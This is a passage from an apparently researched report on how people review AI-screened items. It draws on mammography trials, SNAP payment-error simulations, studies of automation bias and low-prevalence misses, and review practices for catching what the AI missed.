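Sweden tried more cautious arrangements first. In ScreenTrustCAD, which ran in 2021 and 2022, the AI read every mammogram alongside two radiologists, and a human consensus meeting settled disagreements. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, one radiologist plus the AI detected 261 cancers, against 250 for the two radiologists. Sossavi and colleagues give the detection rates per 1,000 women: 4.84 with all three readers, 4.70 with one radiologist plus the AI, 4.50 with two radiologists and 4.43 with the AI alone. The AI alone would have called back only about half as many women as the radiologists. That was encouraging for people who wanted to leave scans unread, but these rates, like AITIC's, count only the cancers found at screening.

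MASAI, a randomised trial in southern Sweden, has since reported on the cancers that came later. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the trial's procedure. In the AI group, one radiologist read each scan that the AI system, Transpara, scored from 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologist first read the images without the AI's marks and then looked again with them. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Scans that the AI failed to process went to standard double reading, which is a sensible default for any system. Among the first 80,000 women, the procedure reduced readings by 44.3%.

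The trial randomised 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
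| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, but it ruled out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones, but Gommers and colleagues present those comparisons as descriptive only.

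The rise in sensitivity came mostly from additional cancers found at screening. Based on the published rates, the AI group had roughly 75 more screen-detected cancers but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would have surfaced after the two-year follow-up, and finding them early may have helped those women. Others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity rises in either case, so the interval cancer rate is a better measure of whether the programme is missing fewer of the cancers that matter.

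MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two radiologists for most scans. It provides no evidence on whether a programme can go from one radiologist to none, because at least one radiologist read every scan in the trial.

### GEMINI: the AI rereads what people passed

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, an evaluation in the Aberdeen area of Scotland in 2023. Two readers examined each mammogram as usual, with a third settling disagreements, before anyone used the output of an AI system called Mia, which ran in the background. If the readers decided not to call a woman back but the AI had flagged her, two or three senior readers looked at her images again with the AI's marks.

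This happened for 1,345 of the 10,889 women in the evaluation. The senior readers called back 55 of them, and 11 had cancer, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive. In four of the 11 cases, the images had already been cleared at arbitration before the AI flagged them.

The programme had to review about 122 prompts for each additional cancer. Most reviews were quick, with 63% taking 30 seconds or less. Reviewers most often dismissed a prompt because an earlier mammogram, which the AI could not take into account, showed that the suspicious area had not changed. Some of the 1,290 dismissed prompts may have been right, as some were in Warren and colleagues' study, but the three-year follow-up that could reveal this is not yet available. A stricter AI setting would have produced 896 prompts and found 10 of the 11 cancers.

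Eisemann and colleagues' German study had a similar safety net with a much higher threshold. Vara alerted radiologists when they had just passed one of the scans it rated most suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted about half. Of the women concerned, 204 turned out to have cancer, or one for every 11 alerts. This yield was far higher than GEMINI's, but the second radiologist might have caught many of these cancers anyway, because the alert came after only one radiologist's decision. In GEMINI, the whole routine process had missed the 11 cancers.

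Rereading adds work, so de Vries and colleagues also tested ways to reduce it. They specified 17 workflows in advance. Two only added rereading, five replaced the second reader with the AI for some scans, and ten did both. They ran one rereading workflow live and simulated the rest from recorded decisions. In the main combined workflow, the AI replaced the second reader when both it and the first reader classed a scan as normal, and senior readers still reviewed the AI's prompts. This would have found all 117 cancers, left callbacks about the same and reduced human readings by 19% to 31%, depending on how many people reviewed each prompt. A person would still have read every scan. The simulation assumes that first readers would work just as carefully if they knew that no colleague would read after them, which only a live trial can test.

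These results apply only to women whose scans the AI read. After opt-outs and unusable images, 17,153 women were eligible. The AI never received the scans of 4,992 of them because an old coding error made the software time out after 30 minutes of inactivity. It rejected the scans of another 1,260 as outside its intended use. More than a third of the eligible women therefore had no AI reading. In GEMINI this did no harm, since two people had already read every scan. If people had read only the scans the AI flagged, more than 6,000 women could have had no reading at all.

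### Food assistance: errors that are not in the file

Mammography AI and radiologists use the same image, which usually shows any cancer that is present. In administrative work, the file may contain no evidence of an error, even when there is one.

The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, a state whose payment errors amount to 6% or more of its benefits will have to pay part of the benefit costs. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) simulated several ways of checking cases before payment, using errors that government auditors had recorded in real cases. The simulation assumed, without running any AI, that a language model would compare the documents in each case with what the caseworker had entered and flag the discrepancies. Such a model could detect a wage copied wrongly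 from a payslip but not a job that the applicant had never mentioned.

Under his assumptions, the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, and a reviewer who checks a correct flag fixes the error 80% of the time. Reviewing only the flags therefore corrects 64% of the visible errors and none of the invisible ones. Of the 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) that start at or above the 6% limit, this brings 19 below it. When reviewers also examine unflagged cases, starting with those a separate statistical model rates riskiest, the number rises to 26.

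In Massachusetts, checking every AI flag still leaves the state above the limit, and more staff can't help because there are no flags left to check. In California, checking flags is enough to bring the state below the limit, and it takes about a tenth of the staff time of ordinary review. Reviewing the riskiest cases without any AI flags brings 25 jurisdictions below the limit, but typically takes about seven times as much staff time as the combined approach. The flags are therefore valuable mainly because they save time on the errors the AI can detect.

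The result for AI-only review depends heavily on which errors the AI can detect. With a narrower list of detectable errors, AI-only review gets only 14 jurisdictions below the limit, while the combined approach still gets 25 below it. If the AI could also detect unreported information, all 27 would get below the limit without any ordinary review.

The simulation also shows how a flag can lead reviewers to miss other errors in the same case. In the combined approach, reviewers check only the flagged discrepancy in a flagged case, so one who corrects a wage and closes the case may miss an error in the rent. This is one reason the District of Columbia stays above the limit.

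Chohlas-Wood probably makes ordinary review look too good by assuming that a ten-minute check of, say, earned income has a 50% chance of correcting every error there, including income the household never reported. A reviewer reading the same documents as the AI may have no better chance of noticing an undisclosed job. To find it, the reviewer would need another source, such as an interview or an employer's wage records. Having a person read the unflagged items helps only if that person can see something the AI could not, or can interpret the same material better.

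### When to leave low-risk items unread

The main argument for leaving low-risk items unread is that readers are scarce. Warren and colleagues put the UK's shortage of clinical radiologists at 30%, forecast to reach 40% by 2028. Reading low-risk scans also yields little. Among the examinations that Vara tagged as normal, radiologists called back about 68 women for every cancer they found, compared with about 7 across the whole study. When Eisemann and colleagues modelled leaving those examinations unread, the AI group's advantage in cancer detection over the control group fell only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and callbacks fell by 15%. Radiologists could spend the saved time on harder cases.

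That argument holds only under four conditions. The AI must have given every unread item a valid score, and anything it couldn't process must go to a person. Low scores must continue to indicate low risk as equipment and patients change. The misses must not be concentrated in one group of patients or one dangerous type of cancer. The time saved must go to the hard cases, which won't happen if managers cut staff instead.

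One argument against leaving scans unread is that a cancer missed by the AI can't be caught until symptoms appear or the next screening. A single human reading would give another chance to catch it, and we can estimate the extra work from AITIC. If one radiologist had read each of the 19,917 unread scans, the AI strategy would have saved 32% of readings instead of 64%. Radiologists in the German study spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged as normal. At that speed, the additional reading would take about 216 hours, or 20 hours for each of the 11 known cancers if the radiologist caught them all. Tomosynthesis takes longer to read, which would raise the hours per cancer, but finding cancers that the standard readers also missed might lower them.

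Whether 20 hours is too much depends on what else those hours could achieve. A service with a long queue of women waiting for follow-up tests might save more lives by using the hours for those tests, but one with enough radiologists has little reason to leave the scans unread. Reading everything also makes sense only if readers would catch a good share of the AI's misses. That depends on how often they miss the same things as the AI, and on whether they keep searching carefully through thousands of scans that the AI has labelled normal.

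For breast screening, the evidence for having at least one human reader is stronger than the evidence for leaving some scans unread. MASAI randomised its participants and followed them for interval cancers, while AITIC took place at one centre and did not. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies published up to the end of 2025 and concluded that AI was justified as a second reader and for sorting scans, but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. The review came too early to include either trial's 2026 results, and AITIC's are the stronger challenge to its conclusion. Even so, AITIC's researchers called for more study of the safety and legal questions that unread scans raise, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. A programme that can't have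 people read every scan could start by leaving some ordinary mammograms unread and keep one reader for tomosynthesis, where most of AITIC's known misses were.

Many organisations outside medicine never face the choice in this form. Nobody is going to read all 98,200 unflagged items in the earlier example, so someone has to choose which ones to read. Items that the AI couldn't process should come first, followed by those that scored just below the threshold and the types on which the system did badly in testing. Chohlas-Wood's approach suggests adding items that look risky on a separate measure, because a second method with different weaknesses may find misses that the AI's own scores would rank last. A random sample of everything else is also necessary, since all the other choices depend on somebody's idea of where the misses are.

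## How people search when the AI has flagged nothing

A person who looks at every item can still miss what the AI missed, even when it is in plain view. The AI's marks draw attention away from the rest of the image, and people take the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing is there. People are also bad at finding things that rarely turn up, and AI misses are rare.

### Automation bias

According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, aviation researchers were the first to describe automation bias. In the 1990s, psychologists studying automated cockpit aids distinguished errors of commission, in which a pilot follows a wrong instruction from the aid, from errors of omission, in which a pilot fails to act because the aid raised no alarm. Later researchers documented the same bias in doctors who used decision-support software.

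The best-known experiment with radiologists tested how they respond to wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system that did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

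| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The table compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so part of each gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. Sánchez also points out that real systems make far fewer errors and that no patient's care depended on the readings.

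The bias also occurs with advice from humans. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

When the AI misses a cancer, the radiologist may have nothing on the screen to question, whereas a wrong rating at least gives them something to disagree with.

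### The Nottingham eye-tracking study

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how readers respond to cancers that an AI has missed. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with marks from a commercial system made by Lunit. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

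| What the AI did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Marked a cancer | 26 |
| Missed a cancer | 14 |
| Wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram | 14 |
| Correctly left a healthy woman's mammogram unmarked | 6 |

Of the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, a typical reader found ten without AI (median sensitivity 71%) and five or six with it (39%).

The readers also looked around less. On those 14 cases they made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues, who attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort and fewer pauses when the AI had failed to highlight the correct area. That description also covers images where the AI had marked some other area, so the study did not only test images with no AI marks.

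The loss of sensitivity probably wasn't due only to readers looking less, since the fixation rate fell by about 6% while median sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked at a cancer, felt unsure about it, and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

The AI's false alarms did less harm. When the AI had wrongly marked healthy women's mammograms, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, where the AI displayed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. If so, a weak mark can affect readers in much the same way as no mark.

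Every reader saw the cases first without AI and then with it, so the order may explain the results. If the readers simply became more reluctant to raise an alarm the second time, they would have found fewer of the missed cancers and cleared more of the healthy women, which is what happened. But their gaze changed only on cases the AI had got wrong, and a general change of habit should have shown up on other cases too. Giving half of the readers the AI in the first round would have tested this explanation directly.

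Taib and colleagues called the work a pilot study. It used one vendor's software, and the readers had little experience working with AI. The study is decent evidence that missing marks can do harm, but with ten readers and 14 missed cancers, the 32-point loss is a very rough estimate of how much.

### When marks narrow the search and accuracy still rises

An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), had a more favorable result. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Half of the women had cancer.

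| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Share of the breast that fixations covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |

The radiologists became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, although the changes in sensitivity and specificity, taken separately, could have been due to chance. They spent about the same time on each examination but looked longer at lesions and covered less of the rest of the breast.

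This helps when the AI has marked the right place. If the cancer is somewhere else, the radiologist has given that area less attention than they would have without the AI. The averages above combine both situations, so a large improvement on marked cancers could hide a loss on unmarked ones.

The radiologists had to click a button to see the AI's marks, but they could see its overall risk category before clicking. *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025) quotes the researchers as suggesting that the radiologists first searched in their usual way, then looked mainly at the marked areas after clicking. This would explain why they took about as long as before to first look at the lesion. It also suggests that the timing of the marks affects how much of the breast a reader searches.

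The overall score can also influence the search. In *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, a 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Gommers said that low scores had probably reassured the radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases. Hospitals hope AI will speed up the reading of normal cases, but the same reassurance is harmful when the score is low because the AI has missed a cancer.

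### How much reassurance the AI's silence justifies

Readers have reason to be reassured by an unmarked image, because a good system flagging nothing is evidence that the target is absent. They go wrong when they give that evidence too much weight.

Take the system in the running example, which misses 10% of targets and correctly leaves 99.1% of the other items unflagged. Suppose a reader notices a faint shadow and, before considering the AI, puts the chance that it is a target at 20%. This corresponds to odds of 0.25 (20 to 80). If the AI's result is independent evidence, the reader should multiply those odds by the AI's miss rate and divide by its specificity:

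0.25 × 0.10 / 0.991 ≈ 0.025

The chance has fallen to about 2.5%. A reader who follows up anything above 5% would have followed up the shadow without the AI, but now will not.

However, the 10% miss rate is an average over easy and hard targets, and a faint shadow is a hard one. If the system misses half of all faint targets, the odds become 0.25 × 0.50 / 0.991 ≈ 0.126, a chance of about 11%, so the reader should still follow up the shadow. Someone who knows only the system's overall recall will trust the absence of a flag too much on hard targets, where a second opinion is most useful.

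Telling people that the AI found nothing may be worse than showing them no message. For *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) ran four experiments in which students looked for cancers that the researchers had edited into 30 of 300 mammogram images. In two experiments, a message appeared only when the software suspected cancer. In the other two, every image carried a message, such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent". The software was wrong about a third of the images in all four experiments.

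The students missed more cancers when every image carried a message. They also relied on the software more, with a wider gap in detection between the cancers it had flagged and those it hadn't. They missed the fewest when suspicious images carried a firm "Cancer Present" message and the others carried none.

None of the participants was a radiologist, and no group worked without the software, so these experiments can't show whether either design was better than unaided reading. The experiments are still a reason to be wary of labels like the "normal" tag in the German study of Vara.

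### Rare targets

People are more likely to overlook a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The targets an AI misses are rare, so people would overlook more of them even if they ignored the AI completely. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in simulated baggage scans. Reducing the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% made the miss rate four times as high, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. Across many later experiments, miss rates rose from about 10% to 30–40% when targets became rare, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

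The usual explanation is that people change their standards, while their ability to tell a target from a harmless object stays much the same. Once they learn targets are rare, they demand stronger evidence before reporting one and give up the search sooner. Eye-tracking studies support the claim that they give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Boredom may also cause many misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people from the general public and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

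Professionals doing their real jobs also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. The share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half of the mammograms showed cancer, and missed 12%.

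The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were detectable. In the laboratory, each was found by at least one of the six radiologists, and seven were found by all six. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. But people presumably take more care when they believe the patients are real, so motivation is unlikely to explain the higher miss rate in the clinic.

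AI makes the remaining targets even rarer. A person reading the unflagged pile in the running example is looking for a target that appears about once in 1,000 items, and the known cancers in the AITIC trial's unread scans were rarer still. The laboratory experiments seldom use targets nearly that rare, because a participant would have to look at thousands of images to see a handful of them.

Cancer is still rare among the higher-risk scans that AI leaves for people to read. In an editorial on the Gommers eye-tracking study, quoted by Hall, Wolfe noted that about 0.4% of women screened have cancer. Even if AI removed half of the scans, the share with cancer among the rest would rise only to 0.8%.

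The effect also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they were told whether their answers were right. After a long run of confirmed negatives, people seem to learn to expect nothing. Reviewers of unflagged items seldom get such feedback, which might protect them somewhat. But the radiologists in the hospital experiment also got no immediate feedback on the cancers they missed, and they still missed many more in the clinic.

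### A Swedish test of rarity and AI together

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, examined both influences on the same mammograms. They took 758 examinations from a Stockholm hospital's screening programme, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists read the examinations in pairs and discussed anything either reader had flagged. They did this first without AI and then, after six weeks, with it.

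| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, where cancer was rare | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Without AI, the study radiologists found far more of the cancers than the original screeners had, and raised many more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the set and became more willing to flag it. Prevalence may not account for the whole difference, because the study radiologists were also not the original screeners, had no earlier images to compare, and knew that nobody would be called back because of their decisions.

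Adding the AI moved both figures closer to the AI's own. Its marks led the radiologists to 16 more cancers, but they missed 39 that they had found without it. After seeing the AI's output, one reader withdrew 66 alarms and added two, and the other withdrew 102 and added four. Most of the withdrawn alarms were false, but 25 of the first reader's and 32 of the second's were for women who had cancer.

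The alarms that readers withdrew were mostly about doubtful findings, as the calculation with the faint shadow would predict. They withdrew only 8% of their alarms about calcifications, which tend to stand out, but 17% to 29% of those about distorted tissue, a subtler sign. Detection also fell more for small cancers. The number of invasive cancers detected dropped from 134 to 119 among those up to 15 mm across, and from 134 to 128 among larger ones. AI tends to miss smaller cancers, so the lack of a flag may discourage readers from reporting the kind of cancer AI is worst at finding.

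The exact figures deserve little weight because there were only three readers, two of whom were study authors. The three also always worked without AI first, as the Nottingham readers did.

### Why AI can still improve screening

In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found a larger share of cancers than standard double reading. Colonoscopy trials have also found more with AI. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Detection can rise overall even if people become much worse at finding the targets the AI misses, because the AI marks many more targets than it misses.

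Suppose there are 1,000 cancers and the AI misses 100. If readers behaved as they did in Nottingham, they would find 71 of those 100 without AI and 39 with it, a loss of 32. To make up for that, they would have to find 32 more of the 900 cancers that the AI marks, which is a gain of about 3.6 percentage points. In general, if the AI misses a share m of the cancers,

gain needed on marked cancers = loss on missed cancers × m / (1 − m)

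| Share of cancers the AI misses | Gain needed on the others to offset a 32-point loss |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 8.0 points |
| 35% | 17.2 points |

The last row matches the Nottingham test, where the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers. With so many misses, even very helpful marks might not have offset the loss, whereas a modest benefit is enough to offset it when the AI misses 10% of cancers.

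MASAI's overall result is compatible with such a loss. Sensitivity was 6.7 points higher in the AI group. If the readers in that group had lost 32 points on a tenth of the cancers, a gain of 11 points on the rest would have produced the same result. Nobody knows whether this happened, because overall sensitivity doesn't show gains and losses separately. The two groups also used different reading procedures. For scans with high scores, MASAI's radiologists first looked at the images without the AI's marks, which may have limited any harm.

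The 32-point figure applies only where readers would otherwise find most of what the AI misses. In the NHS data, for example, human readers also missed many of the cancers that Google's AI missed, so the lack of an AI flag could not have reduced detection of those cancers.

Laboratory studies may also make AI look more harmful because their readers perform unusually well without it. The Swedish radiologists found 81% of cancers unaided, but their detection rate fell to 75% with the AI, which found 69% alone. The original screeners had found only 61%. The same AI might have improved the detection rate of readers like them, although the study didn't test this. Readers with less specialist training may also have more to gain. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* reports that the journal *Radiology*, a week after publishing the Nottingham results,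 published a study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists.

Even if the total number of cancers found stays the same, using AI could still do harm, because the cancers people miss because of it may be more dangerous than the extra ones it helps them find.

### From the laboratory to daily work

A hospital can't use the laboratory results to estimate how many cancers its own readers will miss because of AI. In Nottingham, nearly a quarter of the cases were cancers the AI had missed, but a radiologist who read 5,000 low-scoring scans a year would see two or three such cancers if they were as common as the known ones in AITIC.

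It isn't clear whether this difference would make radiologists in a clinic do better or worse than the Nottingham readers. The Nottingham readers had many chances to notice that the AI was fallible, whereas a radiologist in a clinic may go months without seeing it fail and come to trust it more. In an editorial on the study, quoted by Hall, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced radiologists used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. On the other hand, radiologists in a clinic are responsible for real patients and can usually consult earlier images and medical records. They also learn a particular system's weaknesses over time, if somebody tells them about the cancers it missed.

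Long use of AI may affect people's skill as well as their trust. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, which compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres began using it routinely. The share of these colonoscopies that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the decline was real, the endoscopists were becoming worse at the searching needed to catch what an AI misses. But the study covered only three months on either side of the change and did not assign patients at random, so a different mix of patients could also explain the decline.

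All of these experiments involved images. A lawyer reading emails the software discarded is also looking for rare targets and knows the software found nothing, so some loss of vigilance seems likely. But reading a message line by line is a different task from scanning a picture, so the mammography figures are no guide to how large that loss would be.

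## Review practices that help people catch the AI's misses

Telling reviewers to pay more attention is unlikely to work for long, because they will still be looking for something they rarely find. Organisations can instead change how the review works. Researchers have tested some of these changes in experiments, but others are only recommendations.

| Practice | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
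| Looking before the AI's output appears | A few seconds per item | Experiments, with disappointing results |
| Separate assessments and a ruling | Adjudicators' time | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Planted items with prompt feedback | Preparing and removing the items | Laboratory experiments and long use in airports |
| Limits on volume and time | More staff | Airport rules, with little research behind the exact limit |
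| Separate auditors for unflagged items | A second team | Recommendation only |
| Training on the system's known failures | Collecting the failures | Mostly recommendation, with some experimental support |

### Looking before the AI's output appears

The software hides the AI's marks and scores until the reviewer has examined the item and saved a finding. The reviewer can change the finding after seeing the AI's output, but the software keeps both versions. If saving takes ten seconds per scan, a radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year will spend about 14 extra hours a year.

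Reviewing the material before seeing the AI's findings stops the AI from narrowing the first search. Radiologists in the MASAI trial worked this way on higher-risk scans, but the trial didn't compare this order with any other, so nobody knows how much it contributed to the good results.

The reviewer can still defer to the AI afterwards. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical radiologist who worries about a lesion's faintly spiky edges, sees that the AI gave it a low score, and reports it as probably benign, though it turns out to be an invasive cancer.

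Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six breast radiologists in Milan read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps of the areas that influenced it. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's BI-RADS ratings by one category. The radiologists saw half of these altered ratings before deciding and the other half afterward, when they could still revise their decision. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the results.

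| | Followed the wrong rating when they saw it first | Changed a correct finding to match the wrong rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 33.9% (61 of 180) |
| AI with heatmaps | 17.8% (32 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Deciding first seems to have given little protection. The two columns measure slightly different things, since some radiologists in the first might have chosen the wrong rating without any help, while those in the second had the right answer and changed it. These percentages don't predict how often radiologists would accept a wrong rating during real screening, because the test made errors far more common than they would be in a clinic, and a shift of one category is easier to accept than a blatant mistake.

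An unaided first look may therefore be most useful as a record of what the reviewer found before seeing the AI's output. If the reviewer then withdraws a finding, a second person can check it. In the Swedish experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, about a third of the alarms that readers withdrew were for women who had cancer. Half of the women in that experiment had cancer, so a second look would find cancer much less often in ordinary screening, but it would be an easy way to recover cancers that a reader had already noticed.

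Reviewers may also do worse on the first look when they know the AI comes next. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which physicians detected less when they expected AI support. A manager has reason to suspect this if reviewers save a first reading of "normal" within a second or two and make nearly all their findings after the AI's output appears.

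### Heatmaps, outlines and saved results

Heatmaps roughly halved the errors in Milan, but they may do less for real misses. The researchers altered the AI's ratings, but the heatmaps probably still reflected its original analysis, so a radiologist could have noticed that the two didn't match. When an AI really misses a cancer, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may support the error. The heatmap round also came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice.

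Pesapane warns trainees that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He advises using the heatmap as a prompt to look again.

In an experiment published in 2023, researchers in Rhode Island tested two simpler changes. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, three of them with results from an invented AI. The AI was wrong on 12 images, labeling four images with cancer normal and eight healthy images abnormal. In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would not stay in the patient's file. In another, the AI outlined the suspicious area on images it labeled abnormal. The table shows how often the five radiologists in the final analysis made errors on those 12 images.

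| Session | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results kept, no outline | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results deleted, no outline | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results kept, with outline | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results did harm in every session, but the radiologists missed fewer cancers with outlines than without. The outlines can't have pointed to the cancers the AI missed, because it had called those images normal. The researchers suggest that outlines saved effort on the abnormal images and left radiologists more attention for the rest. But the session with outlines always came last, and the improvement was only two or three of the 20 readings of cancers the AI missed.

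Radiologists also raised fewer false alarms when they thought the AI's results would be deleted, perhaps because nobody could later point out that they had contradicted the AI. The difference in missed cancers could easily have been due to chance. Deleting the results would be a poor remedy, since an organisation needs them to investigate misses. It could keep them in an audit log outside the patient's file, but reviewers who know about the log may be just as reluctant to contradict the AI.

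### Separate assessments followed by a ruling

A stricter arrangement never shows the reviewer the AI's answer. A University of Glasgow project on using AI to appraise research studies has a person judge each study first. The AI then judges it without access to the person's answer, and after a comparison of the two, an adjudicator settles the disagreements. Suppose a team applies this to 40 clinical trials, with ten yes-or-no questions about each:

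1. A reviewer answers the questions, notes the passage that supports each answer, and locks the file.
2. A colleague gives the AI the same trials and questions, but none of the reviewer's notes.
3. The colleague compares the 400 pairs of answers and lists every disagreement.
4. An adjudicator who took no part so far goes back to the trial reports, rules on each disagreement and records the reason. Hiding which answer came from the AI is a sensible precaution.
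5. The adjudicator also checks a random sample of the answers on which both agreed.

If the reviewer and the AI are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 72 of 400 answers and agree on about four wrong ones, which comparing their answers can't reveal. A random sample of 30 of the 328 agreements has only about a 30% chance of including even one of those four. Such a sample is useful mainly for detecting a large shared blind spot, such as a question that both misunderstood.

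The main drawback is the time it takes the adjudicator. Woelfle, Hirt and Janiaud (2024), in *Benchmarking Human–AI collaboration for common evidence appraisal tools*, found that the language models of the time appraised studies less well than people did. Pairing a person with a model seemed likely to reduce a second reviewer's work on checklists for the reporting and methods of systematic reviews, but not on a more complex tool for judging clinical trial design. Models have improved a lot since, so a team should test a current one on its own questions before relying on these results.

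Even when a person and the AI assess a case separately, the adjudicator who settles their disagreements can rule wrongly, as happened in the London study of Google's mammography AI. An adjudicator who nearly always sides with the person, or with the AI, may be ruling from habit. Following up some of the dismissed findings would help show whether that habit is justified.

### Planted items with prompt feedback

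Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a gun, bomb or other weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns immediately that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, because real threats are unusual. The system also records each screener's performance. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take remedial training. In that paper's laboratory experiments, planted targets helped people detect rare ones.

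To adapt this to AI misses, an organisation would plant items that the AI has previously failed to flag and show them to reviewers unflagged. Someone would have to remove the planted items before they triggered real action, such as a letter to a patient who doesn't exist.

In the running example, a reviewer who reads 1,000 unflagged items will see about one real target. Adding 20 items with planted targets raises the share of items with a target from 0.1% to about 2% and increases the reading by 2%.

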